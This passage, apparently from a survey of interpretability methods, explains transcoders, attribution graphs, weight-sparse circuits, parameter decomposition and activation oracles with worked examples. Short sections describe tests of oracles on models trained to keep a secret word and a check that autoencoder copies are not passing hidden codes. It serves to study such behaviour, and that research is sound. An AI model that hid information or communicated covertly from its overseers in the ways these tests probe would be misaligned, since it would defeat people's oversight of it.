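This exact match is very weak evidence that the two models work alike, because the error terms guarantee it. Suppose an MLP outputs 3 and the transcoder estimates 2.4. An error term of 0.6 brings the total to 3. A useless transcoder that always outputs 0 would get an error term of 3 and reach the same total. The totals can differ only when a disturbance changes the activations while the error terms stay fixed. If the disturbance raises the MLP's output to 4, the working transcoder's estimate might rise to 3.4, for a correct total of 4, while the useless transcoder's total would stay at 3.

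A more informative measure is how much of the output comes from features rather than error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to an error term. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each part's direct input that does not come from error terms, with more weight given to influential parts. If a chain has three steps and error terms supply a tenth of the input at each, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

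### How the model completes an acronym

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model reaches its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge gives one node's direct contribution to another, calculated as the source's activation times a connection weight. Because the attention patterns and divisors are frozen, a feature's total input, before its threshold, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

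Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model correctly completes with "DAG". The graph contains three main paths, one for each missing letter. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote a D at the start, features for "Analytics" promote an A next, and features for "Group" promote a G at the end. The letter features feed into features for longer strings, such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", which promote the output. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym that starts with N.

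The researchers grouped features by hand, and each of these labels stands for one group. For example, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and spellings, but all feed the same later features. "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph does not explain.

Some made-up numbers show how to read such a graph. Suppose "say DA_" receives 3 from "Digital", 2 from "Analytics" and −1 from everything else, for a total of 4. If somebody reverses the sign of the "Digital" features' activations, their contribution becomes −3, the total falls to −2 and "say DA_" switches off. "Digital" supplies half of the input to "say DA_", ignoring signs. If "say DA_" supplies 0.4 of the input to the output and "Digital" supplies another 0.1 directly, then the overall influence of "Digital" on the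 output is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. For a whole graph, let A be the table of all these shares. The influence along paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix, the table equivalent of the number 1.

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers use these influence figures to decide what to delete. For a similar acronym, "IASG", their usual setting left 55 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.70. When they deleted less, 236 nodes remained and the score rose to 0.87.

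### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the surrogate. To test whether it also describes the original model, Ameisen and colleagues change a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. In the acronym example, reversing the features for each word weakened the features for its letter, and reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "Say DA_".

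Some of these successes are nearly automatic. When attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same simple arithmetic the researchers used to draw the graph. If A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, so the informative result is whether C weakens too. The tests are also fairly lenient, because the researchers usually try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. They often have to push features well below zero before the output changes much.

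In a broader test on 20 prompts, they disabled every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, so the graph is a good but imperfect guide to which features matter to which others. In another, they disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The mismatch grew over later layers, and the changes differed even more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed the activations better.

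An addition problem shows how specific the predictions can be. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one group of paths for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which would make sense if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit while the paths for the size of the sum still worked. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two parts of the calculation but did not predict every answer.

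### Insight on a quarter of prompts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a wide range of Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour. In one example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph shows both a path through Texas features and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas step, because the intervention produced the answer the proposed mechanism predicts.

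The method also showed that the model can choose a rhyme before it starts a line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose only when it reached the end of the line. Asked for a rhyme to a line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line. Suppressing its preferred word could make it write a line ending in the other. The researchers found words planned in this way in about half of the poems they examined.

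They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in these cases the explanations cover only a small part of what the model does. They call the method a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to describe a model.

### What the graphs leave out

The graph's largest omission is why the model attends to one token rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't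 show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Error terms have no incoming edges, so a researcher who traces a path back to one can go no further. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder is likely to reconstruct unusual inputs like this one badly, and these may be the inputs researchers most want to explain.

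The graph also leaves out inactive features, even though their inactivity can be the reason for an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for well-known people. To explain why the model answers confidently, researchers have to notice that the "can't answer" features are off, but they must already suspect this to add those features to the graph.

Sparsity does not guarantee features at a useful level of detail, either. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into features for narrower contexts. The features became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a larger surrogate can capture more of the computation and still be harder to summarise.

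The fixed connections between features have been disappointing as well. In principle, they describe the surrogate on every input. But millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Even many of the largest positive connections in the 18-layer model linked features that never occurred together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. The connections became much clearer when Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features involved in two-digit addition. They could see, for example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feeding a feature for numbers ending in 5.

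### Open replications

Researchers from five organisations repeated and extended this work, mostly on small open models, in a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They reproduced many of the findings, although the mechanisms in small models tend to be simpler. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes one of these replications. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than separate ones even with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically.

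One experiment in the joint report shows that a replacement model can match the original's outputs more closely while its features explain less of them. The researchers trained a set of transcoders for GPT-2 further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence, a measure of the gap between the two models' probabilities, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, which means that features accounted for slightly less of the output than before. The researchers suggest that other ways of combining the two training goals might do better.

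According to the joint report, transcoders can also "shatter" the geometry of a model's activations. Other researchers have found that language models represent numbers on a spiral and add them with trigonometry, much as small networks do for addition on a circle. The attribution graphs instead contain features that work like entries in a table, one for each combination of digits. Both accounts may fit the outputs on every prompt tested, but a reader of the graphs alone could miss the general method. In toy networks, researchers have also found transcoders that add steps the network doesn't perform or omit steps it does.

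The tools now take fewer resources to use, but the surrogates are still large. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library that was used to train a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 across that model and GPT-2. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* provides ready-made autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing them involved training more than a trillion parameters, over 20 times the total in the five Gemma models. Some researchers instead train a sparse network to compute alongside the dense one, with bridges between them.

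### Image classifiers

Images test whether transcoders can replace a network when the important information is spread over many positions. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained them for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. CLIP divides an image into patches and collects a summary at one extra position, called the [CLS] token. The researchers replaced the MLP outputs in all twelve layers and measured accuracy on a set of 100 kinds of object:

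| Positions replaced | Separate transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.42% | 80.42% |
| [CLS] token only | 80.46% | 80.86% |
| All positions | 70.10% | 68.90% |

The result for the [CLS] token is less impressive than it looks, because the original MLPs still process every patch and the token draws on those patches through attention. Replacing the MLPs everywhere with the cross-layer transcoder lowers accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, even though the transcoder captures about 90 per cent of the variation in the MLP outputs. Most of this loss comes from the early layers, since replacing only the last five layers leaves accuracy practically unchanged.

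Kim and colleagues describe the residual stream after each layer with autoencoder features, instead of replacing the MLPs separately, and estimate how strongly each feature affects those in the next layer. This omits the details of attention and gives much smaller graphs. In a standard vision transformer, their feature circuits recovered 94 per cent of the preference for the target class, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 61 per cent for circuits made of neurons. Kim and colleagues capped every score at 100 per cent, so overshooting could not inflate the average. But when they disabled a circuit's features in one layer, the circuit's features in later layers lost only about 55 per cent of their activity on average. Much of what drives the later features therefore bypasses the proposed connections.

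Others have applied transcoders to models that combine images with text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a separate transcoder for each layer and keeps the errors as nodes in the graph. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies how Gemma 3 4B connects words to what is in a picture, but cautions that its samples are small and come from a single model.

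### Image generators

An image generator starts from random noise and removes it over several steps, so the same network runs repeatedly on increasingly clear pictures. For the generator FLUX.1, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained transcoders that take the current step into account. They drew graphs for 20 features that respond to parts of the image. At the first of four steps, 90 per cent of the influence in the graphs came from processing the prompt. By the last step, 95 per cent came from the image itself.

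An intervention supported this result. Suppressing a group of text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72 per cent of images, while suppressing the same features during the last two steps never removed it. Earlier work had shown that generators rely on the prompt mostly at the start, so the graphs recovered a known pattern and added detail about which layers are involved.

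These graphs are less complete than the best ones for language models. For features of the image, other features account for 46 per cent of the target's input, and error terms for 30 per cent. Some of these errors arise because the researchers stop tracing after a fixed number of steps. Each graph also explains only one feature at one step, and 38 later blocks of the network have no transcoders.

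Mazur and colleagues then asked whether a graph helps choose which features to change, compared with simpler methods. FLUX.1 tends to draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and varied how they chose the three. An annotator who did not know which method had produced an image judged 240 images for each:

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
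|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| "Red" and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage for colour over choosing features that are often active together was not statistically significant, but using the graph destroyed fewer objects. For a blue strawberry on a white plate, however, suppressing the features from the graph destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images, probably because the network relies on redness to draw one. The interventions multiplied each feature's activation by −80. They show that the features can control colour, but such extreme changes reveal less about how the network normally uses them.

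## The view that the network's own weights should be made readable

A transcoder approximates a layer, and an attribution graph needs error terms wherever the approximation is inaccurate. Rudin's objection applies here too, because the part the explanation gets wrong may be the part that matters. Some researchers therefore prefer to explain the network's own weights, so that the explanation doesn't depend on an approximation.

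*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical reason. A transcoder has a different structure from the layer it replaces, so understanding one of its features does not show which of the network's weights to edit. The difference in structure also makes it hard to predict how the network will behave on text unlike the text researchers studied.

An exact list of a network's weights is usually unreadable, as ARC found with only 432 weights. Researchers have tried training networks whose weights are easier to read from the start, and splitting the weights of existing networks into simpler pieces.

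### Training a network with few connections

A neuron in an ordinary language model connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes training networks with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections per neuron. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily serve many unrelated functions, and training is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

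Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. Their sparsest models had about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task by learning an on-off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream. Nodes switched off were held at their average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving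 the right answer a probability of 86 per cent every time.

Circuit size is the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the model depends on them. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and shrank its circuits.

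### A circuit that closes strings

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full.

It relies on one attention head. An attention head multiplies the current token's query by each earlier token's key to get a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and returns the average of the tokens' values, weighted by those shares. The circuit works as follows:

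1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first of these neurons as its key and the other as its value. The last token's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value to the last token. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

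Suppose the key is 8 on the opening mark and 0 on ten other tokens, and the query is 1. Each token's share of the attention is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the opening mark gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 10), or 99.7 per cent. If the opening mark's value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head returns almost exactly 1 or −1.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore hope researchers could find such a circuit by following the edges, without first choosing a task. However, some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training text.

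### Predicting errors from the bracket-counting circuit

Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is a list inside a list. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found does not really count the brackets:

1. A channel in layer 2 is active on every opening bracket.
2. An attention head with a query close to zero gives all tokens practically equal shares, so it returns the average of that channel over the whole context. The model treats this average as the depth of the list.
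3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets.

An average depends on how many tokens there are, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough nested list would fool the model into closing only one bracket. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment would make it close two brackets after a flat list. Some made-up numbers, with a threshold of 0.15, show why:

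| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets closed | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |

Both predictions were right. On long lists, the errors closely followed the activation of the channel that stores the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, although the researchers had never analysed their circuits.

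This is good evidence that a low-level description can predict a network's outputs. Somebody who knew only that the model can tell flat lists from nested ones would have no reason to expect length to matter. The circuit gives a reason and predicts the direction of the error. The researchers tested long lists on the whole model rather than the pruned circuit, so the result does not depend on a choice of ablation. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of their repeated-name test without the circuit. That seems less likely for the long-list test, though a tester who tried enough odd lists might have found the same errors.

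The dense models' failure is weaker evidence about how they work. They may also average, but any method whose signal fades as the context grows would fail in the same way.

Gao and colleagues analysed only three of their circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In the bracket circuit, they removed some redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and parts that the description leaves out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines the variable, and a later head uses the name to find that place and fetch the type.

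### Circuits that pruning can invent

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and on the third the advantage was smaller and less consistent.

Drori then pruned a model for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Nobody had trained the model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. So pruning can assemble a circuit from parts that the model never uses together in that way.

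A further test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits did this, and they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gives the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent in those cases, so these circuits would mislead anyone who used them to predict its answers.

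Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. He also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which made his circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. This criticism does not apply to the tests on long lists, which used the unpruned model, but it does apply to the claim that circuits are 16 times smaller. Drori suggests checking whether that claim holds with a pruning method that also requires faithfulness.

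### Bridges to a dense model

Interpreting a weight-sparse model explains only that model, and the models people use are dense. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge between them before every attention and neuron layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back.

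Besides learning to predict text, the sparse model and its bridges had to produce translations that matched the real activations, and keep the output close to the dense model's when a computation started in one model, crossed a bridge and finished in the other. Training covered only computations with a single crossing. Eight layers that can each be dense or sparse allow 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so most received no direct training.

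To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's channel for quote type to the value it takes for a single quotation mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

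With bridges, the sparse model is again a surrogate for the dense model. The tests show that a readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to something that controls the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes it with the same few connections. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

### Cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of this might be avoidable, but Gao and colleagues think networks with scattered zeros will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. leogao (2025), the lead researcher, writes in a forum post that nobody is likely to train the most capable models this way. The aim is to build a fully understood model of moderate ability, perhaps on the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

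Even that is some way off. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. More capable models may also do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparse training would not help.

Limiting how many neurons are active, instead of how many connections they have, may be more efficient. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. In 14 of 15 examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the model's chosen word at least 95 per cent of its usual probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense one with the same loss. Its neurons are easier to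 describe, but each still has a full set of connections, so limiting activity does not make the individual weights readable.

### Splitting a trained network into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into components. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for components that add up to the original weights, are each as simple as possible, and are needed in as small a number as possible for any given input. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, those weights should form one component, and removing it should not affect answers about anything else.

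The earlier example of superposition, with three features sharing two neurons, shows what a decomposition looks like. The table of weights has one column for each feature's arrow, and it splits into three simpler tables:

(A, B, C) = (A, 0, 0) + (0, B, 0) + (0, 0, C)

If only feature B is active, the network needs only the middle table. Braun and colleagues' method found this kind of split in a toy network with superposition, and it recovered the known mechanisms of two other toy networks.

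The method required too much computation for larger networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that requires less. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), this version uses smaller pieces and learns to predict which of them each input needs.

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, then decomposed a whole language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each table of weights as

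W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece UVᵀ reads one direction, V, in the incoming activations and writes one direction, U, in the output. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. For every token, a separate network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply the piece by some number between g and 1, so a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The model's output should stay the same whether they choose these numbers at random or have an adversary choose the most damaging ones.

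The adversary is meant to catch pieces that cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary in a simple test, but removing only one changes the score by 5. A comment on Drori's post suggests that pruning relies on the same cancellation when it finds tiny circuits for almost any task.

The decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use across the model, and an average token needs 205 of them. The model's loss depends on what happens to the others:

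| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column compares each version with the original model partway through its training. With only the needed pieces, the model is about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training, so the short description leaves out much of what the model learned later. The adversary can also still disrupt the model's predictions if it has enough time to search for damaging strengths. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 rounds of searching and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, but they want theirs to be more robust than this.

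The decomposition avoids two problems with transcoders. Transcoder features split into narrower ones as the transcoder grows, but when the researchers allowed the decomposition eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Parameter decomposition also applies to attention. Several heads in layer 1 attend to recent tokens, and much of this behaviour comes from one pair of pieces that spans all of them. When the researchers removed one piece of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply.

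An example with brackets shows how much a short explanation can omit. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. A graph of 14 pieces reproduces this prediction when every other piece is absent, but fails completely when an adversary chooses the strengths of the other pieces. After "< u", the model also favours ">", with less confidence, and a graph needs 162 pieces to explain that prediction and withstand the adversary. The 14-piece graph still identifies important parts, since removing two of its pieces from the full model lowers the probability of ">" after "< u , v" to 0.046.

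Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed what it writes, so that the model tends to complete them as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects, and the researchers chose a favourable case. Still, they were able to locate a behaviour in particular weights and change it as intended. They do not claim to have explained the whole computation, because their graphs show which pieces influence which others but cannot be used to calculate an output.

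### Sparse Weight Decomposition

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches by introducing sparse connections after training. They replace a table of weights W with the product of two tables of mostly zeros, W ≈ AB. This puts a row of new units between the inputs and the outputs. For example, if four outputs all depend on the sum of the same four inputs, one new unit can add the inputs and pass on the total, which takes 8 connections instead of 16.

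The method fixes the number of nonzero entries and chooses A and B to minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over activations h recorded from the network. For one table in GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens were enough, while transcoders and a modified version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method needed about a million. The original version did not reach the same loss even after much longer training. At equal loss, the circuits built from the new units also had fewer connections than those from a transcoder or the modified method. The same held for one table in Qwen3.5-27B. Exact factorisations with dense tables needed more connections, so the advantage comes from the zeros rather than from factorising.

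Replacing all 48 tables in GPT-2 small is harder because the errors accumulate. The loss was 3.90, and retraining the nonzero entries on 21 million tokens lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with Gao and colleagues' method and the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but needed 2.9 billion tokens. However, the retraining rewarded predicting text rather than matching GPT-2, so the result is partly a new network.

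Even without retraining, AB only approximates W, and a closer match to the weights does not always give a closer match in behaviour. With three quarters of the connections removed, fitting the weights directly gave a relative error of 0.37 and fitting the activations gave 0.42, but the version fitted to activations predicted text better. The units can also be hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues found that some of them interact, and warn against assuming that each is independent or has a single meaning.

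### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write rules for those places as short Python functions. For example, one weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

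They scored each rule by removing the weight everywhere and then restoring it only where the rule applies. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.00004, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else recovers only 10 per cent, the rule has picked out the right places. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule recovered at least 75 per cent, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

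The researchers then checked the rules on new text. The stricter figures below count a weight only if its rule worked reliably across ten further samples:

| Model | Interpretable on new text | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports ranges of 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, excluding weights that are exactly zero. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Part of the difference may arise because single weights have smaller effects in dense models, which makes any rule harder to confirm. The percentages varied by up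 to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

No rule passes for most nonzero weights, even in the sparse models. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules cannot express, since few rules use more than two or three neighbouring tokens and none can track whether the text is inside a string. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. For example, a rule could show that a weight in the string-closing circuit matters at opening quotation marks without showing that it helps carry the type of mark to the end of the string.

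## The view that a language model can describe and predict another network

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a language model to write rules for single weights. Others go further and have the language model read a network and answer questions about it. People working unaided can only find fairly short explanations. A large model can work through thousands of numbers and report only the answer someone asked for, so the length of the full explanation matters less. The risk is that a language model can give a plausible answer without reading the network.

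### Scoring descriptions of neurons

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4, its best model at the time, to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
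3. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 9, 1 and 0, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10, 5 and 0. The correlation is 0.92, even though the fourth prediction is far too high.

GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but most scored poorly. Later that year, Jing Huang and others tested some of the best-rated descriptions and found that even these had high error rates. The neurons often stayed inactive on text that fitted their descriptions or responded to text that did not. Changing the neurons' activations also had little or no effect on how the model used the concepts described.

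### Asking questions about activations

LatentQA, a 2024 method, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, which it receives as part of its prompt. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of questions.

An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, called the target. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of question marks and a question, such as whether the target's text is positive. At each question mark, the researchers add one of the target's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, early in the oracle's computation:

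h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The added term has the direction of v and the length of h, so it makes no difference how large the target's activations were.

The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions the target received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, the oracle has to produce the words just before or after those whose activations it is given.

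Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on tasks unlike those they were trained on. In one, 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle could not have copied it. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four such tasks. On one of the secret-keeping tasks, however, having the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is" worked better, and this requires no access to its activations.

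### Answers that the text would give

Many questions about activations are easy to answer from the text alone. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked this with questions from earlier tests, such as the currency of a country the text mentions. A LatentQA reader built from Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 per cent correctly on average, the same as the ordinary Llama model given only the text. With Ministral, the reader answered 61 per cent correctly and the model given only the text answered 68 per cent.

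These tests therefore cannot show that a reader has learned anything about the target. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, and answers based on the recovered text were about as good as the reader's for most types of question. When the reader stored facts that the target did not, it tended to answer with its own facts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes recovering the text an explicit step, and a separate model then answers from that text. This lets a person see what the answer is based on, but by design it is based on the input.

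A stricter test keeps the words the same and changes the information given to the target. The forum post *current activation oracles are hard to use* tested a target that received either a complete problem or one with information missing, such as a swimming pool's area without its length and width. The researchers collected 54 fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that fit naturally into the target's reasoning in either case, and gave the oracle the activations on those words. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on 53 of the 54 fragments, and it never identified the missing information.

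The oracles do detect some things that the text doesn't reveal. When the researchers shifted a model's activations slightly in a "pirate" direction, its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the shift, but a language model that read only the text did not. The workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, concludes that oracles give informative answers mainly on tasks close to their training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training oracles on questions they cannot answer just by recovering the text.

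### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder can be trained without the questions and known answers that oracles need, because its descriptions are judged by how well the original activation can be reconstructed from them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the target model together. The first turns an activation h into a description in plain English, and the second turns the description back into an estimate ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

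Their autoencoders for Anthropic's Claude models reached an R² of 0.6 to 0.8, meaning the estimates accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered this share only slightly, so the two copies do not seem to be passing information in a hidden code.

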